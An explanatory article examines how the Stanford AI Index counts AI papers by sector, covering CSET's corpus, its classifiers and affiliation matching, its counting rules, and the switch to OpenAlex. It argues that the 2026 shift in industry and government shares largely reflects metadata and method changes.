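# Shares of AI research output by sector: academia, industry, government and nonprofits

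## How a paper is counted for a sector

The AI Index is an annual report on AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). It began in 2017, two years before the institute opened, as part of an older Stanford project, the One Hundred Year Study on AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), it is meant to give policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public broadly sourced data on AI. The research and development chapter breaks down the world's AI publications by sector, meaning the type of organisation the authors work for: academia (called "education" in some editions), industry, government, nonprofit or other. Readers use these shares to judge who produces AI research, particularly how much comes from companies rather than universities.

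Through the 2024 edition, the sector figures came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports that there was no settled way to identify AI research in the scientific literature when Georgetown founded CSET in 2019. CSET built its own method, using a collection of scholarly records now known as the Merged Academic Corpus. Licensing restrictions keep CSET from releasing the raw corpus, so outsiders cannot rerun its sector counts and have to rely on the published method. Since the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI has produced the figures itself from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers, authors and institutions.

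### Merging the records

Suppose a university researcher and a company engineer post a paper on image recognition to the preprint repository arXiv in December 2020, then present a revised version at a conference in 2021. Some databases will list the preprint and others the conference version. Unless CSET recognises all these records as one paper, it will count the work more than once for both academia and industry.

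CSET's source databases have changed over time. For the 2023 edition of the AI Index (data year 2021), CSET used Dimensions, Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, arXiv and Papers With Code. For the following edition (data year 2022), it dropped Dimensions and the Chinese database and added OpenAlex, The Lens and Semantic Scholar, according to the appendix of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. In 2025 CSET removed Web of Science and with it roughly 7% of the publications, though this did not affect the AI Index series. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, from CSET's public data tools platform, the Emerging Technology Observatory, describes the loss as fairly even across regions and fields.

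The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the corpus, which now holds over 280 million articles, sets out how the merging works. CSET's software strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from every title and abstract, so that differences of formatting do not matter. It then filters out articles whose title, abstract or DOI (the standard identifier for a publication) occurs more than ten times, because these tend to be short or generic records that cause false matches. Among the rest, two records count as the same article if any one of these conditions holds:

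- At least two of four items match: title, abstract, list of references, DOI.
- One of those four items matches, and so does either the year or the authors' last names.
- The year is the same, and digital fingerprints of the combined title and abstract differ in at most two places.

The two versions of the example paper match easily because they share a title and author last names, even if the authors rewrote the abstract for the conference. If they had also changed the title, and one database had lacked the reference list, the two records might not have been merged. CSET chose the matching rules by testing variants on pairs of records that human annotators had checked, but the Observatory cautions that matching works less well for records with little metadata. The merged record takes the earliest year in any source, so this paper is counted in 2020.

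### Deciding whether the paper is about AI

CSET takes its definition of AI from arXiv, where authors choose subject tags for their papers and editors review the choices. An arXiv paper counts as AI if it has at least one of six tags: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems or robotics. CSET trains a language model on the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers to predict whether a paper fits those tags, then applies the model to papers from everywhere else. This approach is appealing because the definition changes with the field, whereas someone has to keep a list of keywords up to date.

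Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, built the original version with SciBERT, a language model pre-trained on scientific papers. They used the 1,060,321 papers submitted to arXiv from 2010 through 2019, of which 107,380 fell under at least one of the six subjects. On test papers not used in training, 83% of the papers the model labelled as AI had one of the subject tags (its precision), and it found 85% of the papers that had one (its recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 84%. A search with 100 keywords and patterns had a precision of 76% but a recall of only 43%. Models for single subjects generally did less well, with F1 scores from 86% for language processing down to 59% for machine learning.

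CSET has since replaced the model with a classifier based on SPECTER, another language model for scientific text. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) reports 89% precision, 87% recall and an F1 score of 88% for the new classifier. The number of arXiv papers with AI tags had grown by 130% in the meantime, which provided more training data. The test set held 234,353 papers, 37,136 of them about AI. At those rates the classifier finds about 32,300 of the AI papers, misses about 4,800 and wrongly adds about 4,000 others. Stanford HAI's 2023 edition cites the 2020 classifier and its 2024 edition cites the updated one, so the classifier changes partway through HAI's series.

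CSET now trains separate models for AI, computer vision, language processing and robotics. It also labels a paper as AI if any of the three specialised models picks it out. The Emerging Technology Observatory refers readers to *AI on AI* by Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), which studies the use of GPT models to annotate AI publications, for details of the move to SPECTER. Aiken and colleagues mention trials of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for the same purpose.

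These accuracy figures are for arXiv papers, but most of the literature is not on arXiv, and no comparable expert labels exist for the whole corpus. As a partial check, Schoeberl and colleagues ran the newer classifier on papers from 13 leading AI conferences, nearly all of which should count as AI. It identified 81% of them, compared with 50% for keyword search. Even the 81% may overstate its accuracy, because many of the conference papers were also in its training data. One paper it missed, from the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, was about optimisation algorithms for networks. They also compared four ways of finding AI papers in the merged corpus. Together, the four methods selected about five million papers, but all four agreed on only 595,000. The share with a Chinese affiliation ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the method, while the American share barely changed.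 They did not repeat the comparison by sector, but sector shares probably vary with the method too.

Dunham and colleagues found that their classifier performed better on recent papers than on older ones, largely because arXiv had far fewer older papers to train it on. They advise anyone studying change over time to compare the results with models trained on separate periods. The classifier could therefore cause part of a gradual change in a sector's share over a decade, if the early papers it misses differ in sector from those it finds.

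### From an author's affiliation to a sector

Once the image-recognition paper counts as AI, CSET needs to find out where its authors work. Databases usually store affiliations as the authors typed them, so Google may appear as "Google", "Google UK" or "AI Team - Google Research". CSET links these strings to an entry in a registry of research organisations, which records each organisation's type. For the 2023 edition it relied mainly on the Global Research Identifier Database (GRID), and for the 2024 edition on the Research Organization Registry (ROR). Until 2025 the cleaned-up affiliations came mostly from the source databases. CSET then built its own matching system, which added about three million organisation affiliations and lowered some publication counts by correcting errors.

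Each author counts for the sector of the affiliation listed on the paper. A professor who moves from a university to a company counts for academia on the earlier papers and for industry on the later ones. If an author lists several organisations on one paper, each of them counts.

In CSET's data, every organisation is classed as education, company, nonprofit, government or unknown. According to a note in the 2023 edition, hospitals and other healthcare organisations count as nonprofit, and state universities as education rather than government. A radiologist with posts at a medical school and a hospital can therefore produce a "cross-sector" paper alone. This may help explain why academia and nonprofits were by far the most common pairing in that edition.

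A paper can end up without a known sector at either stage. Schoeberl and colleagues found at least one affiliation for 83% of the papers their classifier selected, so roughly one in six had no sector. Other papers have an affiliation that CSET cannot link to ROR, and CSET gives any organisation without a ROR identifier an unknown type. This rule probably undercounts industry more than academia, since a registry of research organisations is more likely to include a university than a small start-up, but that is a guess about the direction of the error.

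### What the corpus leaves out

The corpus covers only public research. The Emerging Technology Observatory notes that military and commercial research in particular may never appear in open sources, and it cannot estimate how much of this research there is. This seriously limits a count by sector, because a company that stops publishing its results disappears from the figures even if it is doing more research than before. Industry's share is therefore its share of the open literature rather than of all AI research.

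Coverage of China is incomplete because many Chinese papers appear only in domestic journals that the source databases do not include. Earlier versions of the corpus had more of these papers, but CSET and many other organisations outside China have since lost access. The classifier also works only on papers from 2010 onwards with an English title or abstract, which narrows coverage further. Because the sector mix varies by country, missing papers from a producer as large as China can also shift the world shares.

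Databases also take time to add new publications, and the Observatory's rule of thumb is that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. For this reason, Stanford HAI ended the publication figures in its 2023 edition at 2021, and the figures in later editions have also stopped short of the edition year.

### Counting joint papers

The example paper has one author in academia and one in industry, and it can reasonably be credited in more than one way. Whole counting gives each sector one full count, while fractional counting gives each sector half a count. A third method excludes joint papers and credits each sector only with papers whose authors all work in that sector.

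The counting method can change a sector's share a great deal. Take 100 papers, of which 80 come from universities alone (*u*), 5 from companies alone (*c*) and 15 from both together (*j*). Universities contribute to 95 papers and companies to 20. Whole counting therefore produces 115 paper–sector pairs from 100 papers, and the analyst has to decide whether to divide by 100 or 115.

| Counting rule | Formula for companies | Companies | Universities | Sum |
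|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counts divided by papers | (c + j) / (u + c + j) | 20% | 95% | 115% |
| Whole counts divided by paper–sector pairs | (c + j) / (u + c + 2j) | 17.4% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Fractional counts divided by papers | (c + j/2) / (u + c + j) | 12.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Papers by one sector alone | c / (u + c + j) | 5% | 80% | 85% |

All four figures for companies correctly describe the same 100 papers. The 20% measures how often companies are involved in AI research, and the 12.5% is a more natural choice for dividing up the credit.

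Stanford HAI does not state outright which counting rule it uses for its percentages, but the appendices to its 2023 through 2026 editions all point to whole counting. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, CSET assigns sectors to a paper through its authors' affiliations, and "papers were counted toward these sectors" wherever the affiliation type was available. The appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) states more explicitly that one publication may count for multiple sectors, and the 2026 appendix repeats this almost word for word.

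Yet the published shares add up as if no paper were counted twice. The five world shares total 100% in both the 2023 edition (data year 2021) and the 2025 edition (data year 2023). The 2023 edition allows a further check because it also reports about 60,000 pairings between sectors among roughly 496,000 papers. CSET counts each pair of sectors once per paper, however many authors are involved. Whole counting would therefore produce at least 30,000 extra counts, even in the extreme case where every pairing came from a paper that combined all four main sectors. The shares would then have totaled at least 106% of the papers with a known sector.

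Stanford HAI most likely divides by paper–sector pairs, as in the second row of the table. This is an inference. Fractional counting would also yield 100%, but it fits badly with the wording of the appendices and with the explicit mention of fractions in the 2023 appendix for two other datasets, one on the nationality of the people behind landmark AI models and one on contributions to open-source software.

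If the inference is right, "7% from industry" means that companies took part in somewhat more than 7% of AI papers. For data year 2021, industry's published share of 7.2% would mean that companies took part in about 8% of papers. This is a rough estimate that depends on how many papers involved more than two sectors and how many had no sector on record. The gap is smaller than in the worked example because joint papers made up a smaller part of the total.

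Dividing by pairs has a less visible effect on trends, because each sector's share then depends on collaborations it has no part in. Suppose 20 of the 80 university papers in the example gain a hospital co-author and nothing else changes. Companies still take part in 20 of the 100 papers, but the number of pairs rises from 115 to 135, so the companies' share drops from 17.4% to 14.8%.

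## Counts from CSET's corpus, through the 2024 edition

The 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions of the AI Index took their sector shares from CSET's corpus. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) warns in a footnote that its publication figures may not match those of past reports, because the data provider and the classification method had both changed. It also kept papers with no known sector in the total, which makes the share of every known sector look smaller than in the later editions. The second row of the table excludes those papers so that all three editions are comparable.

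| Edition year (data year) | AI papers | Academia | Industry | Government | Nonprofit | Other | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (2021), as published | 334,497 | 59.6% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 11.3% | – | 20.8% |
| 2022 (2021), without unknowns | – | 75.2% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 14.2% | – | – |
| 2023 (2021) | 496,010 | 75.2% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 13.6% | 0.2% | – |
| 2024 (2022) | 242,290 | 81.1% | 7.9% | 7.0% | 2.6% | 1.5% | – |

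Industry's share is 6.6% in the 2022 edition, 7.2% in 2023's and 7.9% in 2024's. The first increase comes from revised data rather than growth, because the 2022 and 2023 editions describe the same year. The 2024 edition covers a later year but also uses a rebuilt corpus, so the second increase may not be entirely growth.

The two counts of 2021 show how much the choice of language matters. The 2022 edition covered only papers in English. For the 2023 edition, according to Stanford HAI, CSET also used Chinese keywords for the first time to find AI papers in Chinese. These papers, together with late-arriving records for 2021, raised the total by 48%. The number of theses rose from about 1,100 to about 29,900, and most of the added ones were presumably Chinese. Yet every sector's share changed by less than one percentage point. One possible reason is that CSET could not link many of the Chinese-language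 papers to an organisation in GRID, so they raised the total without entering the sector shares.

### The United States, China and Europe

All three editions also break the shares down for the United States, China, and the European Union and United Kingdom combined. The table below combines government and nonprofits because the line between them shifted in the 2024 edition. The last column gives industry's share of all papers credited to either industry or academia. The figures for the 2022 edition again leave out unknowns.

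| Region | Edition year (data year) | Academia | Industry | Government and nonprofit | Industry ÷ (industry + academia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 (2021) | 70.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| United States | 2023 (2021) | 69.2% | 12.6% | 18.0% | 15.4% |
| United States | 2024 (2022) | 75.5% | 14.1% | 10.5% | 15.7% |
| EU and UK | 2022 (2021) | 68.3% | 7.1% | 24.6% | 9.4% |
| EU and UK | 2023 (2021) | 69.2% | 7.9% | 22.6% | 10.2% |
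| EU and UK | 2024 (2022) | 75.6% | about 9.4% | about 15% | about 11% |
| China | 2022 (2021) | 79.0% | 5.2% | 15.9% | 6.1% |
| China | 2023 (2021) | 77.9% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| China | 2024 (2022) | 81.8% | 7.4% | 10.9% | 8.3% |

Industry's share is consistently highest in the United States, at 14.1% for data year 2022, and lowest in China, at roughly half the American level. China also has the highest academic share. The world figure will therefore change as countries' shares of total output change, even if the sector shares within each country stay the same.

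Before switching to CSET, Stanford HAI used Scopus, Elsevier's database of peer-reviewed publications. Its *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) gives sector figures from Scopus for the same regions, but not for the world. It reports that companies contributed to 19.2% of American AI papers in 2019. CSET's figure for 2021 is 12.6%, which makes American industry's share appear to have fallen sharply.

Most of the difference arises because the Scopus categories overlap. Academia contributed to 89.6% of the same American papers, and the shares for all sectors add up to about 126%. Scaling the shares to total 100%, as CSET's do, lowers the corporate share to about 15.3%. The same conversion gives companies about 7.1% in the European Union and 5.1% in China, very near CSET's figures for 2021. The remaining gap of about three points for the United States could reflect the different years, the different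 sets of papers or CSET's trouble linking some companies to a registry.

### Why the 2023 and 2024 editions do not form a trend

Between these two editions, CSET changed its source databases, stopped including Chinese-language papers, replaced its classifier and moved from GRID to ROR. The 2024 edition reports growth of 1.1% in 2022, to 242,290 papers, which implies about 240,000 for 2021. That is less than half the 496,010 papers that the 2023 edition reported for 2021, although Stanford HAI tells readers of the 2024 edition that the numbers "differ slightly" from the previous year's.

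The loss of Chinese-language papers explains only part of this. (An April 2024 release of the research chapter from Stanford HAI still describes the count as English and Chinese, but the appendix to the full report confirms that CSET used an English-language subset.) The 2022 edition also covered only English, yet it reported 334,497 papers for 2021, about 40% more than the 2024 edition. The gap is proportionally wider for 2010, at 162,444 papers in the 2022 edition and roughly 88,000 in the 2024 one. The revision removed a larger share of early papers than of recent ones, which makes the field's growth look faster.

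The mix of publication types also changed. The 2023 edition counts 85,094 conference papers for 2021, while the 2024 edition counts 31,629 for the same year. Theses nearly disappeared, with about 700 dissertations in data year 2022. This heavy weighting towards journal articles could change the sector mix even if CSET had classified every organisation as before.

The 2024 edition probably classified hospitals differently from earlier editions, since the nonprofit share fell from 13.6% to 2.6% in what was nominally a single year. A note in the 2022 and 2023 editions places both hospitals and "facilities" under nonprofit. In GRID, "facility" is a type for places dedicated to research, such as laboratories and observatories, so the nonprofit category may have included many research institutes as well as hospitals. The 2024 edition has no such note, and its appendix contains no explanation of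 how these organisations were classified.

Papers that left the nonprofit category most likely moved to government, because many research institutes belong to the state. In the older Scopus figures, for data year 2019, government was second to academia in both China (15.6% of papers) and the European Union (17.2%), while medical institutions contributed to only about 1% and 2.5%, respectively. In CSET's data for 2021, however, nonprofits were second in both regions and government was below 5%. Much of what CSET then called nonprofit was therefore probably public research that Elsevier would have called government. In the 2024 edition, China's nonprofit share drops from 11.7% to 0.8%, while its government share rises from 4.7% to 10.1%.

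However, relabelling nonprofits as government would explain only about three tenths of the worldwide fall in the nonprofit share, even if it accounted for all of government's gain. Nonprofits lost 11.0 percentage points, while government gained 3.2, academia 5.8, "other" 1.2 and industry 0.7.

Alternatively, many hospitals and institutes may have dropped out of the classified data when CSET changed registries. A paper by a university and a hospital would then still count for academia, but no longer for nonprofits. If this were the only change, and it had cut the nonprofit share to 2.6%, the other shares would have grown in proportion, to 84.8% for academia, 8.1% for industry and 4.2% for government. The published figures are 81.1%, 7.9% and 7.0%. Government's share is well above the calculated 4.2%, which suggests that some organisations did move into that category, while others either dropped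 out or became part of academia. The published totals are not detailed enough to separate these effects, and the change in the set of papers adds to the uncertainty.

The disappearance of nonprofits could by itself have raised industry's share from 7.2% to 8.1%, more than the rise that Stanford HAI reported. When only papers credited to industry or academia are counted, industry's share barely moved, from 8.7% to 8.9%. The two editions therefore offer almost no evidence that companies' share of the world's AI papers grew between 2021 and 2022. In China, the same measure rose more, from 6.6% to 8.3%. The missing Chinese-language papers are an unlikely cause, since the English-only 2022 edition had put the Chinese figure lower still, at 6.1%. But a change of registry could easily affect one country more than another, so the rise in China is also weak evidence of a real increase.

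### Industry's share since 2010

Comparing years within one edition is safer than comparing editions, because CSET applies the same sources and categories to every year. Each edition's chart of world shares starts in 2010 but labels only the final year's values, and the accompanying text tracks academia over time, not industry. According to the 2023 edition, academia's share had fallen since 2010 in the United States, China and Europe. The 2022 edition had described China as the only area where it was rising. Unknown affiliations may explain the contradiction. If databases recorded affiliations for more papers over the years, academia's share of all papers, including those with unknown affiliations, would rise even as its share of classified papers fell.

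A fall in academia's share could mean that industry's share rose, but nonprofits or government could equally have gained. Counts of joint papers are more direct evidence. The 2022 and 2023 editions both report these counts for data year 2021, but the 2024 edition does not.

| Sectors on the same paper, data year 2021 | 2022 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and nonprofit | 29,839 | 32,551 |
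| Academia and industry | 11,576 | 12,856 |
| Academia and government | 8,087 | 8,913 |
| Government and nonprofit | about 2,480 | about 2,950 |
| Industry and nonprofit | about 1,830 | about 2,260 |
| Industry and government | about 660 | about 630 |

In the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI reported that joint papers by industry and academia had grown 4.2-fold since 2010, which puts the 2010 figure at about 3,060. All AI papers grew about 2.5-fold over the same period, from roughly 200,000 to 496,010. Joint papers therefore rose from about 1.5% of the total to 2.6%.

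The direction of this change is more reliable than the level. The 2022 edition puts joint papers by industry and academia at 3.5% of all AI papers for 2021, rather than 2.6%. The 2023 edition had 48% more papers in total but only 10% more pairings between sectors, so the papers CSET added rarely had authors it could place in two sectors. The 2.6% figure is low partly because many papers in the total have no usable affiliation. If the share of such papers fell between 2010 and 2021, better records would also explain some of the growth in joint papers.

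Closer links between universities and companies may not be the only real cause either, because collaboration in general was growing. Papers with authors in both the United States and China also increased about fourfold from 2010 to 2021.

Still, papers written jointly with universities are a large part of what companies publish. The 2022 edition has 334,497 papers and about 54,500 cross-sector pairings, so counting each paper once for every sector involved gives a total of at most 389,000. If CSET calculated its shares from such a total, industry's published 5.2% is roughly 20,000 papers with a company author. Of these, 11,576, or somewhat more than half, also had a university affiliation. That would leave fewer than 9,000 company papers without a university, under 3% of the world's AI papers for 2021. In the 2021 edition's Scopus data for 2015 to 2019, the United States had the most academic–corporate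 papers, more than twice as many as the European Union, with China third.

Industry's participation in AI research probably rose modestly between 2010 and 2021, mostly through papers that companies wrote with universities. If the share of AI papers that companies wrote without universities held steady, the growth in joint papers would have raised the total share with a company author by about one percentage point. For that total to have stayed flat, the share written without universities would have had to fall by about a point, which is a large drop for a category that made up less than 3% of papers at the end of the period.

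## Counts from OpenAlex in the 2025 and 2026 editions

OurResearch, a nonprofit, launched OpenAlex in early 2022, shortly after Microsoft closed its own academic search service. According to Borrego and Urbano's *OpenAlex* (2025), the catalogue draws mainly on Microsoft's old records and on Crossref, the agency with which publishers register DOIs. Crossref passes on the details that publishers supply without cleaning or completing them. If a publisher leaves out authors' affiliations, OpenAlex has to find them elsewhere or do without them.

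### Selecting the papers

Stanford HAI starts with the English-language papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science. OpenAlex assigns these labels with a deep learning model that considers a paper's title, abstract, journal and citations. Stanford HAI then filters the papers for AI with the CSO Classifier, which matches each one to topics in the Computer Science Ontology. This is a map of about 15,000 research topics, of which 2,369 belong to AI. The classifier reads titles and abstracts in three stages:

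- A syntactic module finds direct mentions of topics in the ontology.
- A semantic module finds related topics that the text does not name, using word embeddings (numerical representations in which words with similar meanings lie close together).
- A post-processing module merges the results, removes outliers and adds the broader topics above those it has found.

For example, an abstract that mentions convolutional neural networks could match that topic directly, and the last stage could then add the topics of machine learning and AI.

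CSET ran its classifier on papers from every field. Under the new method, a paper on finding tumours in scans counts only if OpenAlex files it under computer science. Stanford HAI acknowledges that this may undercount AI research in other disciplines. Hospitals and public laboratories probably do much of that applied work, so the filter may also lower the nonprofit and government shares.

Missing abstracts are another weakness. Borrego and Urbano found that 40% of OpenAlex's records have none. They also cite a study showing that Elsevier and IEEE, two large publishers of computing research, deposited no abstracts with Crossref in 2023 and 2024. The classifier may therefore have only a title for some papers.

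Stanford HAI also dates a paper by its most recent version, whereas CSET used the earliest. It still assigns sectors by the authors' affiliations, and it excludes papers with unknown affiliations from the shares.

### The published shares

The second of these editions is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Edition year (data year) | AI papers | Academia | Industry | Government | Nonprofit | Other |
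|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (2023) | 242,740 | 84.9% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 2026 (2024) | 257,890 | 68.1% | 11.5% | 12.4% | 4.6% | 3.3% |

The move from CSET's corpus to OpenAlex had little effect on industry's share, which was 7.9% in the 2024 edition (data year 2022) and 7.1% in the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition also shows little change over the decade, with academia at 85.9% in 2013 and 84.9% in 2023. The 2026 edition uses the same database and the same stated method, but academia's share is almost 17 percentage points lower than in the 2025 edition, and every other sector's share is more than 50% higher.

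The changes are larger still in the United States and China.

| Region | Edition year (data year) | Academia | Industry | Government and nonprofit | Industry ÷ (industry + academia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2025 (2023) | 75.6% | 16.5% | 7.9% | 17.9% |
| United States | 2026 (2024) | 50.9% | 24.5% | 24.7% | 32.5% |
| China | 2025 (2023) | 84.5% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| China | 2026 (2024) | 54.7% | 18.0% | 27.3% | 24.7% |

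Government alone accounts for 25.1% of the Chinese total in the 2026 edition. In Europe, academia fell from 79.5% to 55.3%.

Converting the world shares into numbers of papers shows how unlikely this is to describe one year's research. The 2025 edition gives no country for 20.7% of papers, and the 2026 edition gives none for 39.3%. If these are also the papers without a sector, the shares are based on about 192,600 papers for 2023 and 156,700 for 2024. Counting each paper once gives the following rough totals.

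| Sector | 2025 edition (data year 2023) | 2026 edition (data year 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 163,500 | 106,700 |
| Industry | 13,800 | 18,000 |
| Government | 9,400 | 19,500 |
| Nonprofit | 3,300 | 7,300 |

The OpenAlex counts imply that universities published about 57,000 fewer AI papers in 2024 than in 2023 and that government bodies doubled their output. Neither change is believable in a year when the total number of AI papers grew by 6%.

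Some of the 2026 edition's figures are also inconsistent, by enough that decimal places in the sector shares mean little. The text says journals accounted for 62.8% of AI publications in 2024, but the chart shows 124,000 journal papers, about 48% of the total. The chart's numbers add up to 263,890, which is 6,000 more than the total reported elsewhere in the chapter. American industry's share is 24.6% in the text and 24.46% in the chart.

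### Where the break falls

Stanford HAI must have recalculated the whole history of sector shares for the 2026 edition, because the 2025 edition's figures for academia, 85.9% in 2013 and 84.9% in 2023, would not fit on the new chart. That chart covers 2013 to 2024, and the highest mark on its scale is 70%. Lines on Stanford HAI's charts sometimes run slightly above the top mark, but a line that reached 80% would have needed another mark, so academia's share must be below 80% in every year shown.

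The drop from 84.9% to 68.1% is therefore a break between two editions and does not measure the change from 2023 to 2024. Academia's share may also have fallen in 2024 within the revised series, but the chart labels only the final year's values. Stanford HAI mentions no revision in the appendix and describes the method there in almost the same words as a year earlier.

The revision probably came from a change in the affiliations attached to the papers, or in how Stanford HAI sorted them into sectors, rather than from a different choice of papers. The 2026 edition reports growth of 6.3% in 2024, which implies about 242,600 papers for 2023, almost exactly the total in the previous edition.

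OpenAlex changed between the two editions. Priem (2025) announced in *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex* that a complete rewrite of the database, called Walden, had become the default version on 4 November 2025. The appendix does not date the data behind the 2026 publication figures. The sector chart gives its source as "AI Index, 2026", while the chart of total papers gives 2025, so Stanford HAI may have calculated the sector figures later, possibly from the new version.

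### Affiliations that disappeared

Stanford HAI says the spike in papers of unknown country probably reflects changes in metadata coverage. Independent evidence from *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) supports this. The study compared OpenAlex before and after the rewrite, using about 13.5 million journal articles published by 25 publishers between 2018 and 2025.

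| Articles with a recorded institution | Published in 2023 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 version | 95% | 61% |
| Walden | 84% | 54% |

The decline began with articles published in 2024, the data year of the 2026 edition. The rewrite then removed institutions from older articles as well, and about 1.28 million fewer articles had an institution than before. Authors' names remained. Elsevier's journals were affected most, with only 6.3% of their 2025 articles having an institution in Walden. Jahn attributes the losses partly to publishers, since Elsevier and Springer Nature do not share affiliations through Crossref, and partly to technical problems at OpenAlex.

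OpenAlex has since repaired some of the damage. Its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that staff filled in 23.9 million missing affiliation strings in the first quarter of 2026, which restored institutions for about 20 million works. A count therefore depends on when someone makes it. In *changing counts of papers linked to institutions?*, a user describes running the same query three times and getting different numbers of papers from 2020 for the same institutions.

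Affiliation data in OpenAlex was already incomplete before these problems. Borrego and Urbano cite a 2024 study that found over 60% of all OpenAlex records lacked some or all of their institutional information, with older papers and the humanities and social sciences worst affected. For AI specifically, *OpenAlex*, a method note from the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, puts the share of publications with affiliation data at about 51%. The observatory selects AI papers differently from Stanford HAI, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 60.7% of papers that have a country in the 2026 edition.

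OpenAlex sometimes has the text of an affiliation but has not linked it to an institution. *Beyond openness* (2025) reports that 68% of articles from Chinese journals had affiliation text, but only 44% had a linked institution. Those journals are not typical of the English-language papers in the AI Index, but the gap shows that Chinese papers can be left without a sector even when OpenAlex lists their authors' affiliations.

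### How missing records change the shares

Missing affiliations don't change sector shares if every sector loses the same proportion of its papers. Suppose companies write 10 of 100 papers and universities write the other 90. If 60% of each group's papers keep their affiliations, 6 company papers and 54 university papers remain, and the company share is still 10%. If 90% of company papers keep their affiliations but only 60% of university papers do, 9 company papers and 54 university papers remain, and the company share appears to be 14.3%.

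In general, if *s* is the companies' true share, and *r*<sub>c</sub> and *r*<sub>u</sub> are the fractions of company and university papers that keep their affiliations, the measured share is:

*s r*<sub>c</sub> / (*s r*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *s*) *r*<sub>u</sub>)

University papers may well have lost more, because Elsevier publishes journals and academics probably place more of their work in journals than company researchers, who often prefer conferences and preprints. But preprints can also lack affiliation data, which would push the error the other way. Nobody appears to have measured the losses by sector.

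The published figures limit how large the effect could be. The proportion of papers with a known country fell from 79.4% in the 2025 edition to 60.7% in the 2026 edition, so about 23 of every 100 papers that would have had an affiliation in the earlier edition had none in the later one. The effect would be largest if all 23 came from universities.

| Sector | 2025 edition (data year 2023) | After removing only university papers | 2026 edition (data year 2024) |
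|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 84.9% | 80.3% | 68.1% |
| Industry | 7.1% | 9.3% | 11.5% |
| Government | 4.9% | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Nonprofit | 1.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |

Even then, missing records would explain only about half of industry's gain and a fifth of government's. This limit is not strict, because some papers may have lost only their university authors' affiliations, and others may have gained affiliations at the same time. But missing records cannot explain why the estimated number of government papers doubled. Something must also have added government affiliations or reclassified existing affiliations as government.

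### Parent bodies and public research institutes

The sector shares depend heavily on how OpenAlex classifies institutions that are neither ordinary universities nor companies. OpenAlex's *Institution types* lists eight types, adopted from ROR, and every institution has exactly one. France's national research centre, the CNRS, is "government", while Germany's Max Planck Society is "nonprofit" and national laboratories are "facility". The AI Index has only five sectors, and its appendix does not explain which of them include facilities and hospitals. If Stanford HAI had started counting facilities as government in the 2026 edition, government's share would have risen in every year of the series.

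ROR (2018) classes the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a government body and a funder, and lists more than 100 organisations beneath it, including the Institute of Automation and two universities. It classes one of the universities, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, as education. A paper from that university counts as academic if the analyst uses the institution's own type. But OpenAlex also gives each institution a "lineage" that contains all its parent bodies, so an analyst who counts by lineage would credit the same paper to government as well.

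Counting by lineage could shift shares considerably even if the papers stayed the same. Suppose universities write all 100 papers in a Chinese sample, and 25 of them come from universities that belong to the Academy. Counting by lineage gives 100 credits to academia and 25 to government, so academia's share falls from 100% to 80%. There is no direct evidence that Stanford HAI switched to this method, but a switch would help explain the size of China's government share. It would explain much less about industry's share, because a company's parent is usually another company.

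False affiliations could have raised all the smaller sectors at once. Borrego and Urbano show a record in which OpenAlex listed organisations named in the paper's funding section as the author's affiliations, along with an apparently unrelated South Korean pharmaceutical company. They also cite a study that found that 24% of the papers OpenAlex assigned to a French engineering school belonged to other institutions. Funders are often government agencies or nonprofits, so mistaking more of them for affiliations would inflate both sectors. It is unknown whether false affiliations became more common with the rewrite.

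The regional figures make a general loss of university records seem even less likely to be the main cause. China, Europe and the United States together produced about 59% of the papers with a known country in the 2026 edition, and their academic shares average about 54%. For the world average to reach 68%, academia's share in India and all other countries would have to be about 89%. The same calculation for the 2025 edition gives 91%. These estimates are approximate because papers by authors in several countries count more than once, but they suggest that academia's share fell sharply in the three regions and hardly changed elsewhere. A gap in Elsevier's records should have affected India and other countries too. Either the cause is how OpenAlex or Stanford HAI handled institutions in those three regions, or the regional and world charts come from different calculations.

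### What is left of industry's rise

Comparing industry only with academia removes the effect of extra government and nonprofit affiliations. On this measure, industry's share of the world's AI papers still rises, from 7.8% in the 2025 edition to 14.4% in the 2026 edition. In the extreme case, missing university papers would raise the share from 7.8% to 10.4%, leaving four percentage points of the increase unexplained.

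Some of those four points could be real growth. But the same measure nearly triples in China, from 8.7% to 24.7%, and corporate research could not plausibly have expanded that much in a year. Inferred affiliations may have contributed. Stanford HAI notes that when a paper does not state an affiliation, OpenAlex may infer one from the author's most recent publications. If a researcher has since moved from a university to a company, their older academic papers could then be counted as industry papers. This could happen more often if more papers lack stated affiliations.

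The 2025 edition's figure of about 7% for data year 2023 is the safer estimate of industry's share, because it agrees with CSET's earlier counts and is based on more complete affiliation data. The 11.5% for data year 2024 may partly reflect growth, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much.

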